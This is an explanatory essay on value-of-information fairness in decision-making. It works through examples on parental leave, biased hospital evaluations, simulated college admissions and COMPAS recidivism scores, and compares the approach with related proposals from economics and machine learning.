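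People can also learn something new from the calculation after they have chosen the essential features. A hospital that agrees that recovery rates are essential may be surprised that its standard performance evaluation fails the test, because its managers had never thought the form favoured anyone.

Declaring as few features as possible essential is not a reliable way to avoid the problem, because it doesn't always make the test stricter. Dutta and colleagues describe an advertisement for a software job that goes only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. Suppose half of each sex has strong skills, and a utility function assigns 1 to each decision that fits this pattern and 0 to every other decision.

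| Essential features | Best average utility without knowing sex | Best average utility knowing sex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Coding skill | 0.5 | 1 | Fails |

Sex alone is useless here, because half the men and half the women should see the advertisement. It becomes useful only when combined with coding skill. A utility function that discriminates against skilled women therefore passes the test when F is empty. Dutta and colleagues require that their measure of unfairness never rise when someone adds a feature to the legitimate list, and VoI-fairness doesn't have this property.

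### Earlier ways of marking features as legitimate

Four proposals that predate value of information fairness also allow some features to excuse a difference between groups. They give these features different names and use them to judge different things.

| Proposal | Legitimate feature | What it helps to judge | Can it be unobserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žliobaitė and colleagues | Explanatory attribute | Gaps in acceptance rates | No |
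| Kilbertus and colleagues | Resolving variable | Causal influence of S on a prediction | Yes |
| Dutta and colleagues | Critical feature | Influence of S on a model's output | No |
| Bohren and colleagues | Reference qualification | Gaps between equally qualified people | Yes |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Essential feature | The utility function | Yes |

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) splits the gap between two groups into a part that an *explanatory attribute* accounts for and a "bad" remainder. In its invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university. 80% of the women choose medicine, and 80% of the men choose computer science. Medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science admits 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, a gap of 22 percentage points.

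To find out how much of the gap in admission rates the choice of programme explains, they give men and women the same admission rate within each programme, halfway between the actual rates. Medicine then admits 20% of applicants and computer science 40%. Because women mostly choose medicine, 24% of them would get in, against 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and the other 10 are bad discrimination. The method assumes that all the bias in the past decisions came from treating men and women differently within a programme. If the university had made medicine more selective because women apply there, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to women's choice of programme.

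The law or domain experts must specify the explanatory attribute. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest that working hours could explain differences in pay. In the US census data they use, men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4, so giving both the same average income would pay men less per hour. But the men earn 2.8 times as much as the women while working only 16% longer, so a legitimate feature may justify much less than the whole gap.

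*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines discrimination using a causal diagram instead of acceptance rates. A *resolving variable* is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, the paper treats the choice of department as resolving. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a chain of arrows runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If no variable is resolving, the attribute must not influence the decision by any route, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the result is a causal counterpart of equalised odds. Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the deliberate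 judgement calls as the heart of the proposal.

Dutta and colleagues distinguish *critical* features, such as a firefighter's ability to lift weights, from general ones, such as reference letters. A critical feature may count heavily even if it creates a disparity. An employer may use the letters to improve its predictions, but only as far as they add no further disparity. A critical and a general feature can each carry no information about a person's group but reveal it in combination. Dutta and colleagues don't excuse the resulting disparity, because the critical feature alone couldn't have produced it.

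The closest concept in economics is the *reference qualification* from Bohren, Hull and Imas's *Systemic Discrimination* (2022). They define total discrimination as a difference in how decision makers treat equally qualified people from different groups, and require the researcher to state what "equally qualified" means. If it means having the same file, only direct discrimination by the current decision maker counts. If it means being equally productive, bias in the file counts too. If everyone is equally qualified by definition, the whole gap between the groups counts.

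They tried this with hiring managers who rated résumés for entry-level jobs, some with distinctively white names and others with distinctively Black names. An earlier study had found that Black applicants were less likely to get through the application process for such jobs. So the researchers gave one set of résumés with Black names as much work experience as white applicants would have had, and another set the smaller amount that Black applicants would have had after that discrimination.

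The managers rated Black and white résumés about the same when both showed equal experience. When the Black résumés showed the reduced experience, the managers rated them about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the white ones, knowing how the difference had arisen. Someone would find almost no discrimination here if they took work experience as the qualification, but a substantial amount if they took the applicants' position before the earlier hiring round.

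For value of information fairness, the corresponding choice is whether to make experience or some earlier measure of ability essential. An employer whose utility function rewards experience passes the test if experience is essential, but fails if only ability is essential and some applicants are borderline, because race helps to predict how much experience an applicant of a given ability has.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

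Economists have two standard explanations of why employers treat groups differently, and the choice of F determines whether the test can distinguish them. Gary Becker's taste-based account, published in 1957, treats an employer's dislike of a group as an extra cost of hiring its members. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the statistical account in the early 1970s to explain the behavior of employers who can't observe productivity directly.

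Suppose an employer wants to hire anyone who will produce more than 57 units. A test measures productivity imperfectly, so the best estimate for an applicant is halfway between their test score and their group's average. Group A averages 60 and group B averages 50. One applicant from each group scores 60. The employer estimates 60 for the applicant from group A and 55 for the applicant from group B, and hires only the first. This is Phelps's kind of discrimination. Becker's employer instead subtracts 5 from the value of anyone in group B.

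Now let productivity, the outcome the employer wants, be the essential feature, and suppose both applicants would in fact produce 60 units.

| Employer | Gain from hiring A | Gain from hiring B | Worth knowing the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-based (Becker) | 60 − 57 = 3 | 60 − 57 − 5 = −2 | Yes |
| Statistical (Phelps) | 60 − 57 = 3 | 60 − 57 = 3 | No |

The taste-based employer fails the test if some applicants would produce between 57 and 62 units, because its dislike changes the decision in that range. The statistical employer passes at any threshold, because group membership was useful only for estimating productivity. When F is the outcome sought, the test therefore excludes taste-based discrimination and permits statistical discrimination. The statistical employer may still reject the applicant from group B when it sees only the test scores.

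If the test score were the essential feature instead, the statistical employer would fail too, because knowing the group changes its decision about people who score 60. Jørgensen and colleagues make a similar choice in their simulated admissions case. But when the score itself is biased, this choice also fails those who try to correct it. The college that wanted to correct unfair grades would fail if grades were essential, because it too uses group membership to improve an estimate. We can't distinguish a stereotype from a correction by calculating the value of information when both improve the estimate in the same way.

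The outcome a decision-maker seeks can also reflect someone else's prejudice. Becker's theory covers customers and co-workers as well as employers. Suppose customers avoid staff from group B. A shop that declares sales essential and maximises them passes the test, even though it may reject members of group B because its customers dislike them. Similarly, the hospital's performance evaluation fails if recovery rates are essential, but would pass if the hospital declared the evaluation itself essential.

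Arrow also raised the possibility that employers' beliefs about group differences cause those differences. If employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to acquire skills, and the group's average productivity falls. Bohren and colleagues produced a related effect in an experiment in which two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Those participants worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated everyone alike. If measured effort is the essential feature, a company that rewards only measured effort passes the test, whatever caused the difference in effort.

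In the parental leave case, choosing quality of work instead of total output as the essential feature rules out one kind of statistical discrimination. An employer who predicts leave to avoid losing hours now fails the test, but one who uses age or sex to predict the quality of an applicant's work still passes.

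## Changing a utility function so that it passes the test

A decision maker could make any failing utility function pass by removing everything except the essential features, but this may remove things the decision maker has good reason to value. Jørgensen and colleagues instead correct the function for the effect of the protected attribute and keep the rest as close to the original as they can.

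### Adjusting hours for parental leave

In the parental leave case, the utility of hiring someone is quality of work, Q, times working hours, W. The paper's repaired utility function uses hours adjusted for leave:

repaired utility of hiring = Q × (W − average hours of people with the same leave status)

In the numerical example, people who take leave average 30 hours a week and the others average 40. Someone who takes leave and works 32 hours therefore has 2 adjusted hours, and so does someone who takes no leave and works 42.

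This function passes the test, but not in a useful way. The paper describes hours as a noisy function of leave. If nothing else affects hours, every applicant's adjusted hours are zero on average, and so is their product with quality. The employer then expects no more from hiring the best applicant than from hiring the worst, or from hiring nobody. With a hiring cost of 36, it would reject everyone. The function passes because, like a constant function, it no longer rewards quality.

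Adding back the overall average of 35 hours solves the problem:

repaired utility of hiring = Q × (W − average hours of people with the same leave status + 35) − 36

For an applicant of known quality, this averages 35Q − 36 with or without leave, the same amount that the employer expected when it knew only quality. The employer therefore hires the same people as it did then, those of quality 2. Because the expected value no longer depends on leave, this function passes at every hiring cost, unlike the original. (If hours also depend on quality, and quality is related to leave, the employer has to subtract the average for people with the same leave status and the same quality.)

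Hours still matter among people with the same leave status. If someone who takes no leave works 44 hours, 4 more than the average for that group, the function counts those hours as 39.

After this adjustment, parental leave can still affect the decision if S records only whether a person takes leave. Suppose half of those who take leave are away briefly and average 36 hours over the year, and the other half are away much longer and average 24. Their adjusted hours, including the 35, are 41 and 29. The function still passes the test, but the employer would gain from predicting who will take a long leave. S would have to record the length of the leave to prevent this.

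### A hospital whose staff favour one group

Jørgensen and colleagues also repair the hospital's performance evaluation, in which only the recovery rate is essential and colleagues' opinions favour one group. They simulate it with two sets of numbers. In the first, S is 1 for the group that colleagues favour and −1 for the other group, and the two groups are equally common. The model is:

- interviewers' impression = S + chance
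- colleagues' evaluation, N = 3 × interviewers' impression + chance
- medical qualifications = 2S + chance
- recovery rate, M = 4 × qualifications + chance
- utility of hiring = 5N + 6M, and rejecting someone brings 0

Each "chance" is a separate, normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. The scales are arbitrary, so a recovery rate can be negative.

Colleagues' evaluations average 3 in the favoured group and −3 in the other. The expected scores of two applicants with the same recovery rate but from different groups therefore differ by 5 × 6 = 30 points, which makes the utility function fail the test.

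The direct repair is to subtract the bias:

repaired utility of hiring = 5N + 6M − 15S

This change subtracts 15 points for doctors in the favoured group and adds 15 points for doctors in the other group. Applicants with the same recovery rate now have the same expected score, 6M, and the function passes the test. The hospital can still take into account the groups' different recovery rates, which average 8 and −8.

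The hospital knows only each applicant's qualifications, interview impression and group when it decides. Under the original function, it predicts a score of 15 times the impression plus 24 times the qualifications. An applicant from the disfavoured group might have an impression of −1, which is typical for the group, and qualifications of 0.3. Their predicted score is −15 + 7.2 = −7.8, so the hospital rejects them. Under the repaired function, their predicted score is 7.2, so the hospital hires them.

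### The closest utility function that passes

Many other functions would also pass, and Jørgensen and colleagues propose choosing the closest fair utility function, which is the passing function closest to the original. They measure distance as the average squared difference between the two functions, under whichever available decision rule makes that average largest.

For the hospital, each utility function considered gives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to group, evaluation and recovery rate if the hospital hires an applicant, and is 0 if it doesn't. Because these functions differ only for hired applicants, the distance between them is largest when the hospital hires everyone. Finding the closest one takes four steps.

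1. Split the evaluation into N = 3S + e, where e is the part of colleagues' opinions that has nothing to do with group or recovery. The original function is then 15S + 5e + 6M.
2. A candidate passes only if group drops out once the recovery rate is known. This requires w₁ = −3w₂, and the candidate becomes w₂e + w₃M. The test puts no limit on w₃, because recovery is essential.
3. The original minus the candidate is 15S + (5 − w₂)e + (6 − w₃)M. Since e is unrelated to the other two terms, the best choice is w₂ = 5, which makes w₁ = −15.
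4. This leaves 15S + (6 − w₃)M. The candidate can't contain the 15S, but the recovery rate is correlated with group, so a larger weight on recovery reproduces some of it. Least squares gives an extra weight equal to the covariance of 15S and M divided by the variance of M, or 15 × 8 / 81 = 1.48.

In the paper, the same quantity appears as 5 × 24/81, where 24 is the covariance between evaluation and recovery rate. The weights therefore change from (0, 5, 6) to (−15, 5, 7.48). The following table compares this result with the direct repair and with a function that ignores colleagues.

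| Utility function | Weights on group, evaluation, recovery | Average squared distance from original | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 5, 6 | 0 | 126 |
| Bias subtracted | −15, 5, 6 | 225 | 96 |
| Closest that passes | −15, 5, 7.48 | 47 | 120 |
| Recovery only | 0, 0, 6 | 475 | 96 |

The result also depends on which features are essential. In another example from the paper, physical strength counts towards the score, and the decision maker guesses it from hair length. If strength is essential, the original function passes. If nothing is essential, the closest function of this kind subtracts each group's average strength. Hair length then becomes useless, and the decision maker has no reason to prefer one applicant to another.

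Limiting the candidates to a simple family makes the calculation easier, and without such a limit the closest function can pass the test on a technicality. In the leave example with a hiring cost of 36, information about leave is valuable only because hiring someone of quality 1 has a utility of −6 with leave and 4 without. Changing the 4 to 0 is enough to pass, since rejecting people of quality 1 is then never worse than hiring them. If the utility of rejection stays at 0, this is the smallest change that works, with an average squared distance of 4 from the original function. The repair that adds back 35 hours has a distance of 62.5.

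But under the smaller change, hiring someone of quality 2 is still worth 24 with leave and 44 without. Suppose an application suggests a 15% chance of quality 2 and an 85% chance of quality 1. The expected value of hiring this applicant is 0.15 × 44 = 6.6 if the employer expects no leave, and 0.15 × 24 − 0.85 × 6 = −1.5 if it expects leave. The employer would therefore hire the applicant in the first case and reject them in the second, even though its utility function passes the test. It is safer to require that the expected value of hiring someone with given essential features be the same whatever their protected attribute. The repair that adds back 35 hours meets this requirement, as do both hospital repairs.

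### Returning the difference through the recovery rate

Subtracting the colleagues' bias reduces the gap between the two groups' average scores by 30 points. The groups' average recovery rates differ by 16, so the larger weight on recovery then adds back 1.48 × 16 = 23.7 points, or about 79% (64/81) of the reduction.

The fraction 64/81 is also the share of the variation in recovery rates that group membership accounts for. The better the essential feature predicts group membership, the more of the removed difference comes back. In the paper's second set of numbers, colleagues' bias causes 96 points of the 126-point gap between the groups. The closest fair function raises the weight on recovery from 1 to 4.06, which restores about 96% of the removed difference and leaves a gap of 122 points.

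Insurers face a similar choice when they leave a protected attribute out of their prices. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) compare two ways to do this. The "unawareness price" is the expected loss given only the permitted information. The "discrimination-free price", which they take from earlier actuarial work, is an average of the expected losses calculated for each group, weighted by the same group proportions for every customer.

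Suppose a driver costs an insurer 300 a year in one group and 500 in the other, regardless of where the driver lives. The groups are equally large, but the more expensive group makes up 90% of drivers in the north and 10% in the south. The unawareness price is 480 in the north and 320 in the south, because drivers with northern addresses are more likely to be in the more expensive group. The discrimination-free price is 400 everywhere. Subtracting the colleagues' bias corresponds to the discrimination-free price, and the closest fair function corresponds to a straight-line version of the unawareness price.

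Zhang and colleagues warn that the unawareness price can still discriminate indirectly. Some auditors test for this by measuring how much the weight on a permitted variable shifts when they leave the protected attribute out of a regression. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, treat a large shift as a sign of proxy discrimination. In quoted premiums, they found that the shift was statistically significant for all 34 Illinois car insurers they examined and exceeded their threshold for practical importance for 16. They adopted the comparison from Pope and Sydnor (2011), whose *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* also proposes a way to remove proxy effects that sacrifices less accuracy than banning contentious variables such as postcodes.

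In the hospital example, a regression of the original score on recovery rate and group gives recovery a weight of 6. Leaving out group raises that weight to 7.48, the same as in the closest fair function. An auditor who tested the repaired score would find no such change, because its weight on recovery is 7.48 with or without group in the regression. To find where the extra weight came from, the auditor would have to compare the repaired score with the original.

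A defender of the closest function can reply that recovery is supposed to be a legitimate reason for hiring, and that giving it more weight makes colleagues' opinions less important. The hiring rates lend this some support. Suppose the hospital hires everyone with a positive predicted score. These are the shares of the disfavoured group that it would hire:

| Utility function | First set of numbers | Second set of numbers |
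|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3% | below 0.01% |
| Bias subtracted | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Closest that passes | 3.7% | below 0.01% |
| Recovery only | 2.3% | below 0.01% |

In the first set, the closest function reverses only about a quarter of the increase in hiring, although it returns 79% of the difference in average scores. It also brings hiring nearer to what it would be if the hospital cared only about recovery. Subtracting the bias helps the disfavoured group more, partly because candidates who are unusually popular for their group can still make up for weak qualifications. In the second set, the closest function reverses almost all of the increase, but a hospital that cared only about recovery would also hire almost nobody from this group.

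The extra weight is still hard to justify to a doctor with a below-average recovery rate. The weight on recovery rose from 6 to 7.48 because recovery predicts membership of the group that colleagues like, not because the hospital decided that recovery was worth more. The increase would disappear if colleagues were unbiased. If the hospital thinks colleagues' opinions count for too much, it can reduce their weight openly. Otherwise, subtracting the bias is easier to defend, even though the result is further from the original function.

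### Estimating the repair from data

A real hospital doesn't know the size of the bias and has to estimate it from past hires. This creates a selection problem, because the hospital never learns the recovery rate or evaluation of a doctor it rejected. Jørgensen and colleagues simulate 10,000 applicants and a past decision rule that hired people with good qualifications and interviews more often, but gave everyone at least a 10% chance of being hired.

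They correct for the selection with *rejection sampling*, which means randomly discarding records until the rest look like a sample of all applicants. The hospital can keep each hired doctor's record with a probability of 10% divided by that doctor's original chance of being hired. It then keeps all the records of doctors who had a 10% chance and 18% of the records of doctors who had a 55% chance. Each applicant, strong or weak, has the same 10% chance of being in the sample, which contains about 1,000 records.

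The algorithm then searches for the three weights:

1. For any proposed weights, it predicts the new utility of hiring from recovery rate alone, and again from recovery rate and group. The first loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two regressions' coefficients, counting group's coefficient in the first as zero. It is zero if group adds nothing.
2. The second loss is the average squared difference between the new utility function and the original.
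3. The algorithm minimises K times the first loss plus the second, starting with K = 1. It doubles K until the first loss is no more than 0.0001.

Comparing regressions is more sensitive here than estimating the value of information directly. In the first set of numbers, knowing the group adds only about 0.19 points per applicant for someone who already knows the recovery rate, while the best average utility is about 31. The gain is small because the recovery rate alone determines most decisions, even though the bias makes a 30-point difference between equally good doctors.

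Jørgensen and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,000 simulated data sets for each set of numbers. The ranges below contain the middle 90% of the estimates.

| Weight | First set: exact | First set: mean estimate (range) | Second set: exact | Second set: mean estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | −15 | −14.98 (−16.98 to −13.03) | −48 | −47.99 (−50.43 to −45.50) |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5.00 (4.97 to 5.02) | 2 | 2.00 (1.96 to 2.04) |
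| Recovery | 7.48 | 7.48 (7.29 to 7.69) | 4.06 | 4.06 (3.89 to 4.23) |

(The paper prints the lower limit for evaluation in the first set as −4.97, evidently a slip for 4.97.)

The averages are almost exactly right, but a hospital has only one data set. In about one in ten of the first set of runs, the weight on group was wrong by roughly 2 or more. An error of 2 leaves a difference of 4 points between equally good doctors from different groups, about 13% of the original bias.

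The simulation is also easier than most real cases because the algorithm assumes the correct linear form and the past rule gave every applicant some chance of being hired. If a hospital never hired anyone with a poor interview, reweighting its records could not show how such doctors would have performed.

### Why repairs can stop working

The leave and hospital repairs both work by exact cancellation. Parental leave still reduces hours, and hours still affect utility, but the repair adds a direct influence of leave on utility that offsets this effect on average. A causal diagram therefore still contains open paths from leave to utility, and it can't show that the repaired function passes because that depends on the numbers, which can change.

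Suppose the employer's repair still uses the old averages of 30 and 40 hours after better childcare has raised the average for people who take leave to 34. The function now counts 39 hours for them and 35 for the others. Hiring someone of quality 1 is worth 3 if they take leave and −1 if they don't, so the employer now prefers people who take leave. Knowing whether an applicant takes leave is worth 0.25 per applicant, so the function fails the test.

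The same could happen at the hospital if training halved its colleagues' bias. Subtracting 15S would then be twice the correction needed, and doctors from the formerly favoured group would end up 15 points behind equally good doctors from the other group. The hospital would have to estimate the bias again whenever its staff or applicants changed. An error in the weight on recovery matters less, because the function passes the test whatever that weight is. The error affects only how close the function is to the original.

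A single correction also assumes that the bias is the same for everyone. If colleagues' bias were 10 points among doctors with low recovery rates and 50 among those with high ones, subtracting the average of 30 would overcorrect by 20 in the first case and undercorrect by 20 in the second. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in simulated lending decisions with biased labels. Enforcing demographic parity removed all measured disparities between groups, but only because the simulation represented the bias as a uniform linear shift.

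A function that depends only on quality of work or recovery rate doesn't have this weakness. If the employer ignored actual hours and used 35Q − 36 as its utility function, the function would pass the test however many hours people worked. But the function would assign no extra utility to choosing someone who works more than others with the same leave status. Similarly, the hospital would lose any information colleagues have about a doctor that is unrelated to group. Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how much the decision maker values that information and how often it can check the correction.

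## The repaired utility in simulated admissions and in COMPAS risk scores

In the hospital example, it was clear which measurement was biased. Jørgensen and colleagues also apply their repair to two cases where this is less clear: a simulated college that wants its students to graduate, and American data on criminal reoffending. In both cases the repair is a fixed penalty for members of one group, and its size depends heavily on which features are treated as essential.

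### A college that wants graduates

A mathematics department has 100,000 applicants and admits exactly half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged minority. The college knows each applicant's group, mathematics test score and résumé score. Its utility is the number of admitted students who graduate.

The simulation starts from a hidden quantity, which we can call preparation:

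- test score = preparation ± (0.3 + chance)
- résumé score = preparation ± (1 + chance)
- graduation index = preparation + half the test score + half the résumé score + chance

The sign is plus for the majority and minus for the minority, so minority applicants score on average 0.6 lower on the test and 2 lower on the résumé than majority applicants. The 30% of applicants with the highest graduation index would graduate if the college admitted them.

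If graduation is the essential feature, the college's utility function passes the test, because it depends only on graduation and the decision. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider the test score as the essential feature. The function then fails, because a majority applicant is more likely to graduate than a minority applicant with the same test score. Their repaired function is:

repaired utility = number of graduates − 0.070 × number of majority students admitted

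| | Original | Repaired | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 | −97 |
| Minority applicants admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 | +2,057 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 | +394 |

Because the number of places is fixed, the 2,057 extra minority students replace 2,057 majority students. About 19% of the new students graduate, and about 24% of those they replace would have graduated. The college therefore loses about one graduate for every 21 students replaced.

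This run lost slightly more graduates than average. Over 100 repetitions, the repair reduced the total number of graduates by 76 on average, while adding 2,089 minority admissions and 426 minority graduates. The middle 90% of the runs lost between 31 and 113 graduates.

### Where the 0.070 comes from

Jørgensen and colleagues find the weight by simulating a training set and a test set of 100,000 applicants each, in which the college admits everyone. They use the first set to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating, once from the test score alone and once from the test score and group. They then adjust the weight on the second set until a college that knows both the test score and group does no better than one that knows only the test score. They concede that a real college, like the hospital, may not have such data.

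The equations of the simulation imply nearly the same weight. Among applicants with equal test scores, minority applicants are better prepared by 0.3 on average, because the test understates their preparation. But majority applicants' résumé scores are 1.7 higher on average, and half of that counts towards the graduation index, so majority applicants are ahead by 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55 on the index. In the middle of the range of test scores, this makes the chance of graduating about 27.6% for a majority applicant and 20.2% for a minority applicant. A weight of 0.070 nearly cancels this difference of 0.074.

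The weight only has to cancel the difference at the college's cut-off. If the college admitted the top tenth of applicants instead of the top half, that difference would be about nine percentage points, and the weight would have to rise to about 0.09.

### Applicants with equal scores on both measures

The college doesn't decide on the test score alone. It also sees the résumé, and among applicants with equal scores on both measures, it is the minority applicant who is more likely to graduate. Both scores understate that applicant's preparation, by enough to make it 0.87 higher on average than the majority applicant's. The original rule already takes this into account, because the college knows each applicant's group and wants graduates. The repair adds a second advantage on top of the first. Working through the simulation's equations gives these minimum scores for admission, adding test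 and résumé together:

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | −0.25 | 1.04 |
| Repaired | 0.98 | −0.66 | 1.64 |

A majority applicant who narrowly misses a place under the repaired rule has a reasonable complaint. The original rule already corrected for the bias in the scores as far as it affects predictions of who will graduate, and its cut-off was about a 23% chance of graduating for everyone. The extra 0.6 points do not correct those predictions any further. With them, the college rejects majority applicants with a 25% chance of graduating and accepts minority applicants with an 18% chance.

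The case for the repair looks better if we compare applicants by test score alone, which is the relevant comparison when the test score is the essential feature. Among applicants with a test score of 0.1, around the middle of the range, the original rule admits about 57% of those from the majority and 36% of those from the minority. The repaired rule admits about 51% and 49%. The allowance in the original rule was too small to offset the gap in résumés, and the repair closes almost all of the remaining gap.

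Which comparison matters depends on why minority applicants have weaker résumés. If they had less access to summer schools and tutors, the college may not want to hold the difference against them, even though it predicts graduation. If the résumé records something the college may legitimately reward, the college should count it as essential as well. But with both scores essential, the function fails the test in the opposite direction, because group membership now indicates that minority applicants are better prepared than their scores suggest. At the cut-off, about 32% of minority applicants and 19% of majority applicants with the same combined score would graduate. To pass, the function would need a bonus of about 0.13 for each *majority* student, which would cancel the correction for biased scores.

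For the same college and applicants, the repaired utility would therefore subtract nothing for admitting a majority student if graduation is essential, subtract 0.07 if the test score is, and add 0.13 if both scores are. Scores known to be biased are a poor choice of essential features, as with the hospital's biased entrance exam. This counts somewhat against the paper's own choice, because the test in this simulation is also biased, though much less than the résumé score.

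### Choosing the weight by its results

When the number of places is fixed, a penalty for majority students is equivalent to a bonus for minority students. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) includes such a bonus in an admissions committee's utility function, which adds a constant λ to an applicant's chance of graduating if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group. The paper calls λ "an arbitrary constant" that balances graduation against diversity. Jørgensen and colleagues propose their criterion as a principled way to set λ, and in this simulation it gives λ = 0.07.

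Any positive λ gives an efficient rule, meaning that no other rule produces both more graduates and more minority students. This is an advantage over several constraints on the decision rule, which can reduce both. But any positive bonus has this advantage, so it isn't a reason to choose 0.07 over 0.02 or 0.2.

The main alternative is to choose a weight after seeing what each one would do. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) suggest asking policymakers to compare possible outcomes, then picking the λ that best fits their answers. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for clients' rides to court. If the office gave rides to the clients for whom each dollar did most to prevent a missed hearing, it would favour people who live near the courthouse. With a budget of $80,000, it would spend an average of $7.40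 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. A policymaker could accept a few more missed hearings to make the spending more equal.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also asked 136 Americans about a similar case, in which Black residents lived farther from the court. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients, but answers varied widely within each party.

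*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for several parties. It gives separate utility functions to the decision maker, the people affected, and a social planner who cares how benefits are spread between groups. It then calculates the full range of efficient compromises, which the parties examine before anyone commits to a rule. In its example of German loans, a lender that could set separate rules for each group kept about 98% of its maximum utility when the planner wanted to do the best for the worse-off group. The lender kept less than 75% when the planner wanted no inequality between groups. Someone who had fixed the fairness requirement in advance wouldn't have known how much utility the lender would lose.

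For the simulated college, such a menu could include doubling the weight to 0.14. This would roughly double the number of extra minority admissions, to a little over 4,000. It would also roughly quadruple the number of graduates lost, to about 300, because each further exchange of places reduces the number of graduates by more than the one before. A committee could reasonably prefer this option or prefer to lose no graduates.

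Someone who sees fairness as a rule to follow will be less interested in the menu. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) contrasts this view with one on which fairness constraints are only rough guides to good outcomes. The weight of 0.07 fits the first view better, because it follows from the principle that people with the same test score should be equally attractive to the college, which an applicant can understand and dispute. A weight chosen from a menu reflects what the people choosing it happened to prefer, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the parties' utilities may be contested or badly estimated. But a college that adopts the principle should still calculate the menu. If a weight of 0.07 had meant 5,000 fewer graduates instead of about 100, the college would have had reason to reconsider the essential features.

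Both methods face the legal problem. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that in some contexts US law forbids optimising for parity between protected groups, and a rule that subtracts 0.07 from every majority applicant uses group membership just as explicitly.

### The COMPAS experiment

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published data on its scores in 2016, and this dataset has become a standard test case for research on fairness. Jørgensen and colleagues use the records of Black and white defendants, the two largest groups. The inputs are age, sex, race, number of prior offences, charge degree (misdemeanour or felony) and the COMPAS score itself, from 1 to 10. They argue that the controversial score can be included because a VoI-fair utility function makes it safe to use inputs that would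 look unfair on their own.

The decision here is a new predicted risk, D, between 0 and 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the defendant has a recorded reoffense within two years and 0 otherwise. The original utility is minus the squared error. The average squared error is called the *Brier score* (lower is better). Charge degree is the only essential feature.

To test this function, Jørgensen and colleagues fitted predictions on half of the data and evaluated them on the other half. Among defendants with the same charge degree, being Black increased the predicted risk, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Race therefore has value to someone who knows only the charge degree, and the function fails. The repaired function adds a penalty:

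repaired utility = −(D − Y)² − λ × D, where the last term applies only to Black defendants

They split the data at random into parts of 60%, 20% and 20%. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the first part and used the second to find the λ at which race had the least value given charge degree. They then retrained the models with all the inputs and compared the original and repaired versions on the third part. The table gives averages over 20 random splits, with the smallest and largest values in brackets.

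| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.27 (0.19–0.35) |
| Mean predicted risk, Black defendants | 0.56 (0.55–0.58) | 0.44 (0.40–0.48) |
| Mean predicted risk, white defendants | 0.43 (0.40–0.44) | 0.43 (0.40–0.44) |
| Brier score | 0.205 (0.197–0.213) | 0.215 (0.202–0.228) |

A model that gave everyone the average risk would have a Brier score of 0.250. The original predictions improve on this by 0.045 and the repaired ones by 0.035, so the repair loses more than a fifth of the original improvement.

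It is hard to know whether the public would accept that loss of accuracy. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions. For decisions about prison sentences, 80% of those asked put accuracy ahead of removing bias. This is weak evidence about COMPAS, because the survey's example of bias was favouring brunettes, and the only unbiased option gave highly incorrect results. The COMPAS repair concerns race and has a much smaller effect on accuracy.

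### What the penalty does to each prediction

The effect of λ on a single defendant follows from a short calculation. Suppose a Black defendant's probability of recorded reoffending, given all the inputs, is p. The expected repaired utility of predicting D is then:

−(D − p)² − p(1 − p) − λD

Its slope is −2(D − p) − λ, which is zero when D = p − λ/2. With λ = 0.27, the best prediction is 0.135 below the defendant's actual probability, or zero if that probability is below 0.135. The observed average fell from 0.56 to 0.44, slightly less than 0.135, perhaps partly because predictions can't go below zero.

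The calculation also explains the loss of accuracy. Shifting a prediction by 0.135 adds 0.135² = 0.018 to its expected squared error. Black defendants make up about three-fifths of the two groups combined, so the Brier score should rise by about 0.011, close to the 0.010 in the table.

λ also varied a good deal between the random splits. At 0.19 the deduction is 9.5 percentage points, and at 0.35 it is 17.5. Two courts that followed the same procedure with different random splits could therefore give the same defendant noticeably different scores. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes a related problem. A planner with limited data may settle on one balance between groups and in practice carry out another.

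For race to have no value given the charge degree, the deduction has to equal the gap in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants facing the same degree of charge. That gap is about 0.135, and the gap between the groups' average predictions was 0.13 before the repair. Charge degree therefore explains almost none of the difference between the groups, and the repair removes nearly all of it. Although demographic parity was not a requirement, the result is close to it for average predicted risk.

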